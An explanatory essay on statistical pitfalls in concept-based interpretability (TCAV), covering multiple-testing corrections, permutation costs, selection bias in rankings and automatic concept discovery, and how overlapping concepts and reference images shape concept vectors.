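Benjamini–Hochberg is guaranteed to control the false discovery rate when the tests are independent or have a particular kind of positive dependence. Roughly, this dependence means that a higher p-value for a concept without an effect never makes low p-values elsewhere more likely. With other kinds of dependence among 200 tests, the false discovery rate could in theory reach 29%, which is 5% multiplied by 5.88, the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/200. Benjamini–Yekutieli therefore divides the 5% level by that sum.

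Concept tests do not always meet the condition. If the analyst trains relative vectors for stripes, dots and mesh, each against an equal mixture of the other two, the three difference-of-means vectors add up to zero before scaling, so when two of the sensitivities rise, the third must fall. Two-sided tests, which TCAV studies normally use, can also violate the condition when their scores are correlated. The procedure still tends to stay close to its target for correlated two-sided tests, so the 29% reflects the limits of the proof more than a realistic estimate.

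### The price of permutation tests

The smallest possible p-value with B shuffles is 1/(B + 1). As *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out, 20 shuffles are therefore enough to get below 0.05 in a single test. Testing 20 concepts at five layers for two classes takes 200 tests, which lowers the Bonferroni threshold to 0.00025. Each test then needs at least 3,999 shuffles, and with that minimum, a concept can pass only if no shuffled vector scores as high. A vector trained on shuffled labels can be used for both classes, but the tests still require 399,900 extra classifiers.

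Pfau and colleagues had this problem with RCAV. Doubling the number of layers doubles the number of tests, and each test then needs twice as many shuffles to keep its power after the correction. The worst-case running time therefore grows with the square of the number of layers, so they tested five evenly spaced layers instead of all.

They save time by stopping a test once it can no longer be significant. With 500 shuffles and a correction for 15 tests, the threshold is 0.0033, so two matches are enough to end the test. This probably explains their largest speed-up over TCAV, which was 250-fold. The average was fourfold. Early stopping would help even more with 3,999 shuffles, since a single match would rule out significance. If half of all shuffled vectors match a concept's score, its test would end after two shuffles on average, while promising concepts would need all 3,999.

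Benjamini–Hochberg can also need fewer shuffles if many concepts have strong effects. With 199 shuffles per test, the smallest possible p-value is 0.005, which is the threshold for the 20th smallest of 200 p-values. The procedure would then declare either no results significant or at least 20.

Another solution is to use the same shuffles for the whole family. In each shuffle, the analyst relabels all the concept pictures, recalculates all 200 scores and records only the one furthest from 0.5. A real score is significant if few of these extreme scores are at least as far from 0.5. With 999 shuffles, the corrected p-values can be as low as 0.001, and the method accounts for dependence because every shuffle keeps the same images and layers. But it does not suit raw TCAV scores, because at least one of the 200 shuffled scores will often be exactly 0 or 1, and no real score can be further from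 0.5 than that. The analyst would need a measure without fixed limits, such as the mean sensitivity divided by its standard error.

### Screening directions as geneticists screen genes

Multiple testing can also be a way to find concepts. In *Discovering Concepts in Learned Representations using Statistical Inference and Interactive Visualization*, Janik and Sankaran (2022) propose testing directions in activation space and asking a person to interpret the few that stand out, to avoid having to collect example pictures for each concept. They model the tests on genetics, where researchers test thousands of genes for a link to a disease, expect almost all of them to be irrelevant, and use a correction to limit the share of false discoveries.

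Janik and Sankaran's first version draws random candidate directions and a set of random reference directions. A candidate's p-value is the share of reference directions with a TCAV score at least as high as its own, and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure selects the discoveries. They see two difficulties with this version. They argue that each candidate needs its own reference set, because a shared one would make the tests dependent, but using separate sets takes a lot of computing time. TCAV scores can also reach their maximum, and Janik and Sankaran expect a p-value of zero when this happens.

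The first concern is probably too strict, because comparing independent candidates with one shared reference set creates the kind of positive dependence that Benjamini–Hochberg allows. The second depends on how many reference directions also reach the maximum, because these ties raise the p-value under their formula.

A more basic problem is that the candidates and references come from the same distribution, so each candidate is another random direction and its null hypothesis is true by construction. At a false discovery rate of 5%, the screen would find nothing at least 95% of the time, however strongly the network depended on some of the directions. The candidates would have to come from another source, such as the directions along which real activations vary most.

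Their second version avoids p-values. It calculates one statistic for every candidate and looks for outliers using the local false discovery rate, which is the probability that a direction is uninteresting given the value of its statistic:

local false discovery rate = (share of uninteresting directions × their density at this value) / density of all directions at this value

The method assumes that most directions are uninteresting and estimates the distribution of their values from the bulk of all values. If this estimate predicts two uninteresting directions in a range that contains 20 directions, the local false discovery rate there is 2/20 = 0.1. Selecting only directions with a rate of at most 0.1 keeps their average rate at most 0.1, if the estimated distribution is right. A "false discovery" now means a direction that belongs to the bulk, which is a different null hypothesis from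 having no effect on the output.

Janik and Sankaran replaced the TCAV score with the standard deviation of the sensitivities across inputs, which takes their size into account and worked better with the method. However, a direction that raised the output by the same amount for every input would have a standard deviation of zero and seem uninteresting in the screen, even though its TCAV score would be 1.

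Janik and Sankaran tested this version on 2,000 points drawn at random from a square with sides of length 2. The points belonged to three classes: a disc of radius 0.25 in the middle, the rest of the upper half, and the rest of the lower half. A network with one hidden layer of 20 units learned to classify them with almost no error. They drew 500 random directions in the 20-dimensional activation space, calculated each direction's sensitivities at all 2,000 points, and applied the local false discovery rate for each class. To interpret the selected directions, they used the network's weights to translate them into directions in the square.

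The selected directions made sense given the shapes of the class boundaries. They were generally vertical for the upper and lower classes, which a horizontal line mostly separates, and varied for the disc, whose boundary curves all the way round. Janik and Sankaran also fixed one direction, grouped the points into clusters, and found that sensitivities varied most in clusters near the boundaries between classes.

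This shows that the screen can pick out relevant directions in a network simple enough to draw. Janik and Sankaran describe the agreement as qualitative and did not compare the actual share of false discoveries with the target. They also did not run the screen on a real image network. For GoogLeNet, they built an interactive map on which a user chooses a direction and sees how a class responds. Images along a high-scoring direction for "flagpole", for example, included masts and bridge pillars.

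Random candidates would work poorly in a network of that size. The typical cosine between a random direction and any fixed direction is about 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. This is 0.22 in the toy network but 0.002 in the GoogLeNet layer they used, which has 190,608 activations, so a random direction there would almost never be close to the direction for stripes. Janik and Sankaran recognise that sampling more often where the data lie would be more efficient.

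### Corrections in recent work on language models

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 correct for multiple tests on language models' internal activations, though they don't test TCAV scores. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) examines how context changes the direction that represents whether a statement is true. It compares relevant with random context and applies a Bonferroni correction for 160 comparisons, which lowers a significance threshold of 0.05 to about 0.0003.

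Correction matters less when the results are clear. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) tests three ways of changing activations in six models. After Benjamini–Hochberg correction, 14 of the 18 results remain significant, and most have adjusted p-values far below 0.001. The paper attributes the four non-significant results mainly to behaviour that was already at a ceiling or rare before the change, and to changes that affected too small a part of the model. In *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, seven of 16 results were significant before correction, and six remained significant after Holm's method.

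The largest screens use sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a language model's activations as combinations of thousands of features. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) took the 512 most active of 32,768 features in Pythia-70M, a small language model, and used knockoffs to test which ones help predict whether a film review is positive. The method selected 129 features at a target false discovery rate of 10%.

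The guarantee limits the average share of false positives to 10% over many repetitions of the analysis, and the share in any one list can be higher. The wording Enkhbayar suggests for reports, "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives", therefore claims too much. Enkhbayar also concludes that the other 75% of the features represent noise or spurious correlations, but a feature may just as well have an effect too small to detect, or carry information that another feature already provides. The copies came from a normal distribution, which is a questionable model for features that are zero on most inputs.

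Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, show that even correctly selected features may have little effect. They used 7,063 prompts to select features, applying the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure within each of 11 tasks, and tested the selected features on another 1,755 prompts. For example, given the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Switching off the highest-ranked feature hardly changed this probability, while switching off the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 0.403.

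The researchers chose this example after seeing the results, but the overall pattern was similar. Across four pairs of language models and autoencoders, they predicted whether switching off a feature would raise or lower the output, leaving out features with no effect. Predictions from gradients were right in 91 to 97% of cases, compared with 17 to 35% for predictions from a regression on the activations. Correcting for multiple tests limits how many associations arise by chance, but it cannot show that an association is causal. The accuracy of the gradient predictions is encouraging for TCAV, which also relies on gradients.

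### Two p-values are not a comparison

Even corrected p-values for individual concepts do not show whether two concepts differ. Suppose stripes have an average score of 0.60 and dots 0.57, each with a standard error of 0.04 that covers all the relevant variation. Testing each score against 0.5 gives a p-value of 0.012 for stripes and 0.08 for dots. These results do not establish that the network uses stripes more than dots, because the difference between the scores is only 0.03, with a standard error of √(0.04² + 0.04²) = 0.057, which gives a p-value of 0.60.

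If both concepts use the same reference examples in each run, the analyst should subtract the scores within each run and test the differences. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two scores, the standard error of the difference falls to 0.04, and the p-value to 0.45. *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models* (2026) uses this kind of comparison to study how a model's concept activations differ between staying within a cluster of related items and switching to another. The researchers calculate the difference within each random seed, test it at each layer, and apply Benjamini–Hochberg across the layers of each model.

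The same mistake can happen with layers or networks. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), pairs of related concepts had significantly similar activations at all five layers tested in two language models, Qwen2 and Mistral, after correction for 60 tests. In a third, Phi-3, the adjusted p-values at most layers were about 0.054. The paper rightly calls these results borderline. An adjusted p-value of 0.054 in one model and 0.04 in another would be no evidence that the models differ.

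Comparing concepts directly with each other adds more tests. Twenty concepts form 190 pairs, so comparing every pair at five layers for two classes takes 1,900 tests. An analyst who only wants to know whether the network is more sensitive to stripes than to the other 19 concepts can correct for far fewer tests by choosing those comparisons in advance.

### The top of a ranking is partly luck

An analyst who sorts the concepts by score and discusses the first one has also made a selection, even without calculating a p-value. Suppose 20 concepts have no effect, and their scores vary independently around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest of the 20 scores will average about 0.59, and the highest of 200 such scores will average about 0.64. These values would be fairly unusual for a concept chosen in advance, but they are typical for the highest-scoring concept in a group that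 has no effect.

The highest scores are also exaggerated on average, even when the effects are real. If all 20 concepts had a true score of 0.60 and the same random variation, the highest score would average 0.69, but retesting that concept with new examples would give 0.60 on average. The retest should use new concept examples as well as new reference examples, because the concept may have ranked first due to a chance selection of concept examples.

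If new examples are not available, the analyst can estimate how much of the spread in scores is noise. Suppose the 20 observed scores have an average of 0.50 and a variance of 0.005, while the random variation within each score has a variance of 0.0025. Half of the variance is noise, so a reasonable estimate moves each score halfway towards the average, and a top score of 0.64 becomes 0.57. This works only if the 0.0025 includes the error from the choice of concept examples, which the usual measure, variation between runs, leaves out.

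### Finding and testing concepts on the same images

Selection is harder to notice when a program chooses the concepts. ACE cuts the images of one class into segments, resizes them, and clusters them by their activations. It treats each cluster as a concept and calculates its TCAV score for that same class. Testing clusters on the images they came from can make chance patterns look real. If an analyst picks the best of 20 independent meaningless patterns and tests it on the same data without a correction, it will be significant 64% of the time, compared with 5% on new data.

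*Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)* adds another selection step. It cuts each image into squares, uses a saliency map to measure how important each square is for the class, and clusters only the top 10%. The random squares used for comparison come from other classes. The concept vectors therefore point from those classes towards parts of the image that already seemed important for the class under test, so a high TCAV score is to be expected.

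In an experiment with photographs of cracked and intact concrete, SPACE found one concept in each of two runs. Both concepts showed cracks and scored the maximum of 1.0. This result is probably correct, since cracks are the only feature that distinguishes the two classes. But the researchers tested the layer just before the final output, where each run can score only 0 or 1, as in the earlier examples of late layers. Almost any feature that set the cracked photographs apart could therefore have scored 1.0.

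Finding concepts in one half of the images and testing them on the other half removes patterns that arose by chance in the first half, but the concepts still have the advantage of coming from the class. Savannah grass, for example, would separate zebra photographs from others in both halves, whether or not the network used it. To see whether a cluster matters more than other parts of the same photographs, the analyst could group random patches from the class into fake concepts of the same size, then select and test them in the same way. A cluster of stripes would then have to score higher than random patches of zebra photographs, which is harder than scoring higher than patches of other animals.

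## Whether overlapping concepts can be told apart

A cluster of stripes that scores higher than random patches of zebra photographs may still contain something besides stripes, such as the outline of a leg. Hand-picked examples can have the same problem. If most of the striped photographs also show grass, the vector named "striped" may point partly towards grass, even if its p-value is tiny. Nicolson and colleagues studied this entanglement with generated images, which let them control which concepts occurred together.

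### When every red shape is a triangle

Each image in their dataset, Elements, contains four shapes. In the simple version, a shape is red, green or blue; a square, circle, triangle or plus sign; and solid, spotted or striped. The classes are combinations such as "striped triangles".

Nicolson and colleagues trained a small network on each of three versions of this dataset. In the first, all combinations were equally likely. In the second, only triangles could be red, but they could also be green or blue. In the third, red and triangle always occurred together. For each network, they trained many vectors per concept with different reference images and averaged the cosines between them. Red and triangle had no positive association in the first network and a small one in the second. In the third, their cosine was almost as high as that between two vectors for the same concept.

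They then calculated TCAV scores for "striped triangles", a class that does not depend on colour. In the first network, only stripes and triangles scored high across several layers. In the second, red also scored high. Nicolson and colleagues consider the score for red misleading, because the network correctly classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles and so probably did not rely on red.

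The example images alone could produce such a score. Their examples of red show four red shapes of kinds that occur in the dataset, which in the second version means four red triangles. The reference images are random. Suppose a ninth of the shapes in them are red and a third are triangles, and the layer represents colour and shape as separate parts that add up. The difference-of-means vector is then

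vector for "red" = (1 − 1/9) × red part + (1 − 1/3) × triangle part

If the logit does not depend on the red part and rises at a rate of 3 along the triangle part, the sensitivity to "red" is 2/3 × 3 = 2 for every image, and the TCAV score is 1.0. If the reference images contained only green and blue triangles, the triangle part would cancel out.

He and colleagues produced a more extreme case in GoogLeNet by altering photographs of dotted textures so that their activations in one layer moved closer to those of striped textures. The score of "dotted" for zebras in that layer rose from 0.52 to 0.96. The network and the zebra photographs did not change, so the increase came entirely from the altered concept examples.

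### How the choice of images shapes a vector

The choice of examples can affect an explanation even when nobody has tampered with them. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) examined methods that explain a trained network using a separate collection of images with labelled concepts. Different collections led to very different explanations, which suggests that an explanation may not hold beyond the collection used to produce it. They also found that the labelled concepts were often harder to learn than the classes they were supposed to explain.

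Nicolson and colleagues found that, in ResNet-50, the concepts closest to "sidewalk" included "road", "bicycle" and "hedge". Many of the hedge photographs also showed a path or a road.

The reference images can create relationships between vectors as well. In Elements, the vectors for different colours had negative cosines with one another. Nicolson and colleagues infer that the network has learned that a red shape cannot be blue, so its vector for "red" also means "not blue" and "not green". But some of this opposition would appear even if the network stored k colours in k perpendicular directions of equal length. If the reference images contain all the colours equally often, the vector for red points from the average colour towards red, and the cosine between any two colour vectors is

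cosine = −1/(k − 1)

This gives −0.5 for three colours and −0.2 for six. The negative cosines in Elements were indeed weaker in the version with six colours.

Using the same reference set for opposite concepts can also make their vectors look alike. For the melanoma network, Nicolson and colleagues trained vectors for the regular and irregular forms of each clinical sign, using images without the sign as the reference for both. The vectors for regular and irregular vascular structures had a cosine similarity of 0.11. The regular one had a zero or negative cosine similarity with every other concept. This pattern disappeared when they used random reference images.

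Simple geometry can explain this. If the average activations for "regular", "irregular" and "absent" are equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle. The vectors from "absent" to "regular" and "irregular" then meet at 60 degrees (a cosine of 0.5), because both include a step away from "absent". Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of clinical vectors could produce meaningful TCAV scores. The vectors with random references came from inaccurate classifiers, and the others did not seem to represent the concepts they were named after.

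### Where the concept appears in the image

In many image networks, a layer's output is a grid of positions, and a concept vector has a separate block of weights for each position. Nicolson and colleagues calculate the length of each block, which they call its spatial norm. Where the norm is close to zero, the gradient at that position barely affects the sensitivity. Vectors trained on examples with stripes only on the left had their largest norms on the left.

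Where a concept appears in the example images can change the conclusion of a test. In a network trained to recognise classes such as "striped triangles on the left", vectors for stripes on the left scored high for that class, while scores for stripes on the right often did not differ significantly from those of random vectors. An analyst whose examples happened to have stripes on the right might conclude that the network ignores stripes.

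Photographs can have the same problem. In the melanoma study, the vectors for "dark borders", the black areas along the edges of some photographs, had high norms mainly at the top. Flipping the example photographs at random made the classifiers more accurate and gave significant scores in more layers, but the norms remained almost as uneven. Averages may also hide uneven vectors. In ResNet-50, each vector for stripes favoured some positions over others, and the norms became uniform only when Nicolson and colleagues averaged them over many runs.

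### Whether layers confirm one another

Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing a concept in several layers. To see how far the results should agree, they defined two vectors as consistent if a step along the first vector, in an earlier layer, has the same effect on the later layer as a step along the second:

g(a + v₁) = g(a) + v₂ for every input

Here g is the part of the network between the two layers. They prove that this is possible only if g is linear, apart from a constant and possibly a part that repeats exactly with every step along v₁. Real networks are unlikely to meet this condition. For example, many replace negative activations with zero. A step of 1 then raises an activation of 3 to 4, but an activation of −3 gives zero before and after the step, so no single step in the later layer matches both cases.

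In their experiments, a concept's vectors from different layers matched better than random vectors did, but even vectors optimised to match did not match exactly. They also generated images to fit the vectors for "car". The images for earlier layers contained box-like shapes, and those for later layers contained recognisable parts of cars.

They measured agreement between a concept's TCAV scores across layers as |2p − 1|, where p is the share of significant scores above the average for random vectors. The result is 1 if all the significant scores are on the same side of that average and 0 if they are evenly split. It averaged 0.841 for Elements and 0.868 for ResNet-50. For comparison, a seven-to-one split among eight significant scores gives 0.75. The conclusion could still depend on the choice of layer. In the last layer they tested in ResNet-50, stripes had a positive effect on "tiger"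 and "leopard", while scores from earlier layers suggested that these classes were not sensitive to stripes.

Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026), in *E-TCAV*, asked a narrower question: can the penultimate layer stand in for the layers just before it? This would save time, because the rest of the network is linear there and a single dot product gives the score. They measured agreement as

agreement = 1 − average of |score in the earlier layer − score in the penultimate layer|

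They tested 50 combinations of concept and class, using four types of network and five datasets. Agreement was mostly above 0.75 up to four layers before the penultimate one, but some results were much lower:

| Network and data | Layers before the penultimate one | Agreement, difference of means | Agreement, support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet photographs | 1 | 1.000 | 0.950 |
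| ResNet-50, ImageNet photographs | 5 | 0.244 | 0.443 |
| DenseNet-121, faces | 1 | 0.200 | 0.515 |
| DenseNet-121, faces | 2 | 0.999 | 0.711 |
| RoBERTa, online comments | 5 | 1.000 | 0.474 |

The perfect agreement in the first row is expected because ResNet-50 only averages the activations over positions between these two layers. With difference of means, averaging before or after the subtraction gives the same result, so both layers must produce the same score if they use the same examples. The low value in the second row fits the change that Nicolson and colleagues saw in the late layers of the same type of network, also for stripes and big cats.

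The scale is also lenient, because agreement is still 0.5 when the penultimate layer scores 1 and the concept has no consistent effect in an earlier layer (a score of 0.5). Aslam and colleagues generally recommend difference of means, but suggest a support vector machine for ImageNet because it gives higher agreement between layers. Agreement is a weak reason to choose a method, since the layers' scores can agree and still be wrong.

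He and colleagues go further and build the agreement into the vectors with a method called GCAV. It compresses the vectors from all layers to the same length, trains those for the same concept to resemble one another, fuses them, and translates the fused vector back into each layer. The fused vectors were less vulnerable to the altered dotted photographs, with a rise from 0.38 to 0.49 in the attacked layer. But because GCAV trains the vectors to agree, their agreement cannot confirm the result. Fusion also does not separate similar concepts. In one version of ResNet-50, stripes and zigzags both had an average score of 0.597 for zebras after fusion.

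Even without fusion, agreement between layers is not independent confirmation, because the tests use the same images. If the hedge photographs also show roads, those roads are present in every layer's test. In the melanoma study, many clinical concepts had consistent scores across layers. This at first made Nicolson and colleagues more confident, but they rejected the vectors after checking the classifiers' accuracy and the cosines. Agreement can rule out an accident in one layer, but a second set of examples from a different source would be a better test of what the vector represents.

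### Remedies and their limits

The most direct remedy is to balance the examples so that the other concept is equally common in the concept and reference images. In the earlier table of 1,000 photographs, 90% of the striped photographs but 10% of the others showed grass. An analyst could instead use 50 photographs of each kind (stripes and grass, stripes only, grass only, neither), so that grass would cancel out in a difference of means. Schnoor and colleagues similarly compared birds with and without an attribute within each species.

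Balancing requires labels for the other concept and enough examples of the rare combinations. Aslam and colleagues report that 99.35% of the people with blond hair in the CelebA collection of face photographs do not wear a necktie. Ten thousand photographs of blond people would include only about 65 with neckties. Balancing ten other yes-or-no concepts at once would involve 1,024 combinations. Any unlabelled concepts would remain unbalanced.

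A second remedy changes how the analyst calculates the vector. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, point out that a classifier's weights are chosen to separate two groups, not to find the direction in which a concept changes the activations. Suppose a concept raises unit 1 by 1 and does not change unit 2, but image brightness affects both units equally. A good classifier subtracts unit 2 from unit 1 to remove the effect of brightness, so its vector is proportional to (1, −1). If the logit is unit 1 plus twice unit 2, the sensitivity along (1, −1) is negative, although adding the concept would raise the logit.

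Their pattern-based vector instead measures how each unit's activation varies with the concept label:

pattern for a unit = covariance of its activation with the label / variance of the label

In the example, this gives (1, 0), the correct direction. For yes-or-no labels, the formula gives the same direction as the difference of means.

To test pattern-based concept vectors, Pahde and colleagues added timestamps to photographs of skin, brightened X-rays of hands, and generated pictures of birds with and without particular parts. They compared each picture's activations with and without the concept to find the concept's true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, an image classifier, the pattern-based vectors were closer to this direction than vectors from a support vector machine. But the support vector machine was better at separating pictures with the concept from pictures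 without it. An analyst who picks the vector with the highest classification accuracy may therefore pick one that is farther from the true direction.

Pattern-based vectors remove the influence of features unrelated to the concept label, such as brightness in the example, but they keep any concept that occurs more often in the concept examples. If one unit recorded stripes and another grass, with no noise, the difference of means for the 1,000 photographs would be (1, 0.8), whereas a linear support vector machine could find (1, 0), so neither method is better in every case.

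Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, therefore started from pattern-based vectors and trained the vectors for all the concepts together, penalising nonzero cosines between them to make them perpendicular. On CelebA's 40 attributes, the vectors became almost perpendicular and on average separated the attributes nearly as well as before. Separation improved most for "Pale Skin" and got worse for "Young". When the penalty was too strong, separation became much worse overall.

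In their most convincing experiment, they knew the right answer in advance. They added a timestamp to 40% of the photographs of blond people and 0.5% of the others, so that a network would learn to use timestamps to recognise blond hair. They also added a white box to 50% of the photographs with a timestamp and 10% of those without. They then tried to remove the timestamp's influence by subtracting activations along its vector. Using the original vector improved accuracy slightly on test photographs that all had timestamps but reduced it significantly on clean ones, while the network did well on both with the perpendicular vector.

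Making vectors perpendicular does not show which concept the shared part belongs to, though. Take the earlier vectors for stripes, (1, 0), and zigzags, (0.6, 0.8), and suppose the gradient is (0.5, 1). There are many ways to make the two vectors perpendicular, and the sensitivities depend on which one the analyst chooses:

| Vectors | Sensitivity to stripes | Sensitivity to zigzags |
|---|---|---|
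| Original | 0.50 | 1.10 |
| Turn only the zigzag vector | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Turn both by the same angle | 0.16 | 1.11 |
| Turn only the stripe vector | −0.20 | 1.10 |

If every zebra image had this gradient, the TCAV score for stripes would be 1 in the first three rows and 0 in the last. The penalty treats both vectors alike, so the result depends on which changes to the vectors least reduce their ability to separate the examples. This may have nothing to do with how the network uses the two concepts.

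The simplest check is to report the cosines between concept vectors. Nicolson and colleagues recommend comparing them with the relationships the analyst expects. If "regular streaks" and "irregular streaks" are unusually similar, something is probably wrong with the examples. The report should also include cosines between vectors from different runs for the same concept. A cosine of 0.25 between stripes and zigzags would be low if two runs for stripes typically had a cosine of 0.9, but high if they typically had 0.3. Large tables of cosines are hard to read, and even 32 concepts form 496 pairs. In studies with people, Ramaswamy and colleagues found that explanations become much less useful beyond about 32 concepts. The analyst also can't tell from a cosine whether the overlap comes from the examples or the network.

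### Overlap that belongs to the network

Removing overlap is a mistake if the network does not separate the concepts. In the third version of Elements, red and triangle always occurred together, so the network did not need to represent them separately. Perpendicular vectors for the two concepts would imply a distinction that the network may not make.

Even in the second version, the high score for red may be partly correct. Every red shape there was a triangle, so the network could use red as evidence for a triangle without making more mistakes on test images that followed the same rule. Its perfect accuracy on striped triangles therefore doesn't show whether it used red. Comparing its responses to red and green striped squares could settle the question. If the red ones raised the logit for "striped triangles" more, the network would be using red.

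The same uncertainty affects results on the CelebA face dataset. Using difference-of-means vectors, Aslam and colleagues found that neckties had a score of 1.0 for "not blond" in every layer they tested in three networks. They had expected the networks to learn neckties as a shortcut, so they took the result as evidence that the vectors were right. But neckties mostly appear in photographs of men, so a vector that pointed towards men could have given the same score.

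Erogullari and colleagues made heatmaps of the parts of a photograph that count for or against each concept. With the original vectors, blond hair counted against "necktie" and neckties counted against "blond hair". The researchers suggest that the network treats one as a sign that the other is absent. The effect largely disappeared with the perpendicular vectors. If the network uses neckties as evidence against blond hair, the cleaner heatmaps leave out part of how it works. But the heatmaps cannot show whether the network uses neckties this way, because they trace what each vector responds to, not what changes the network's output.

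To find the source of an overlap, we need to change the examples and the network separately. Nicolson and colleagues changed both at once, because they took each network's examples from the version of Elements it was trained on. Testing the second network with balanced examples from the first version would show how much of the overlap remains when red no longer implies triangle in the examples. We would need to interpret the result with some caution, since that network's training images included no red squares.

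With photographs, an analyst can compare the cosines from balanced and unbalanced examples. If the cosine between stripes and zigzags falls from 0.6 to 0.1 after balancing, most of the overlap came from the examples, and the scores from the balanced set are the ones to report. If it stays near 0.6, the network probably represents the two patterns similarly, and a single result for "stripes or zigzags" would then describe the network better than two separate scores.
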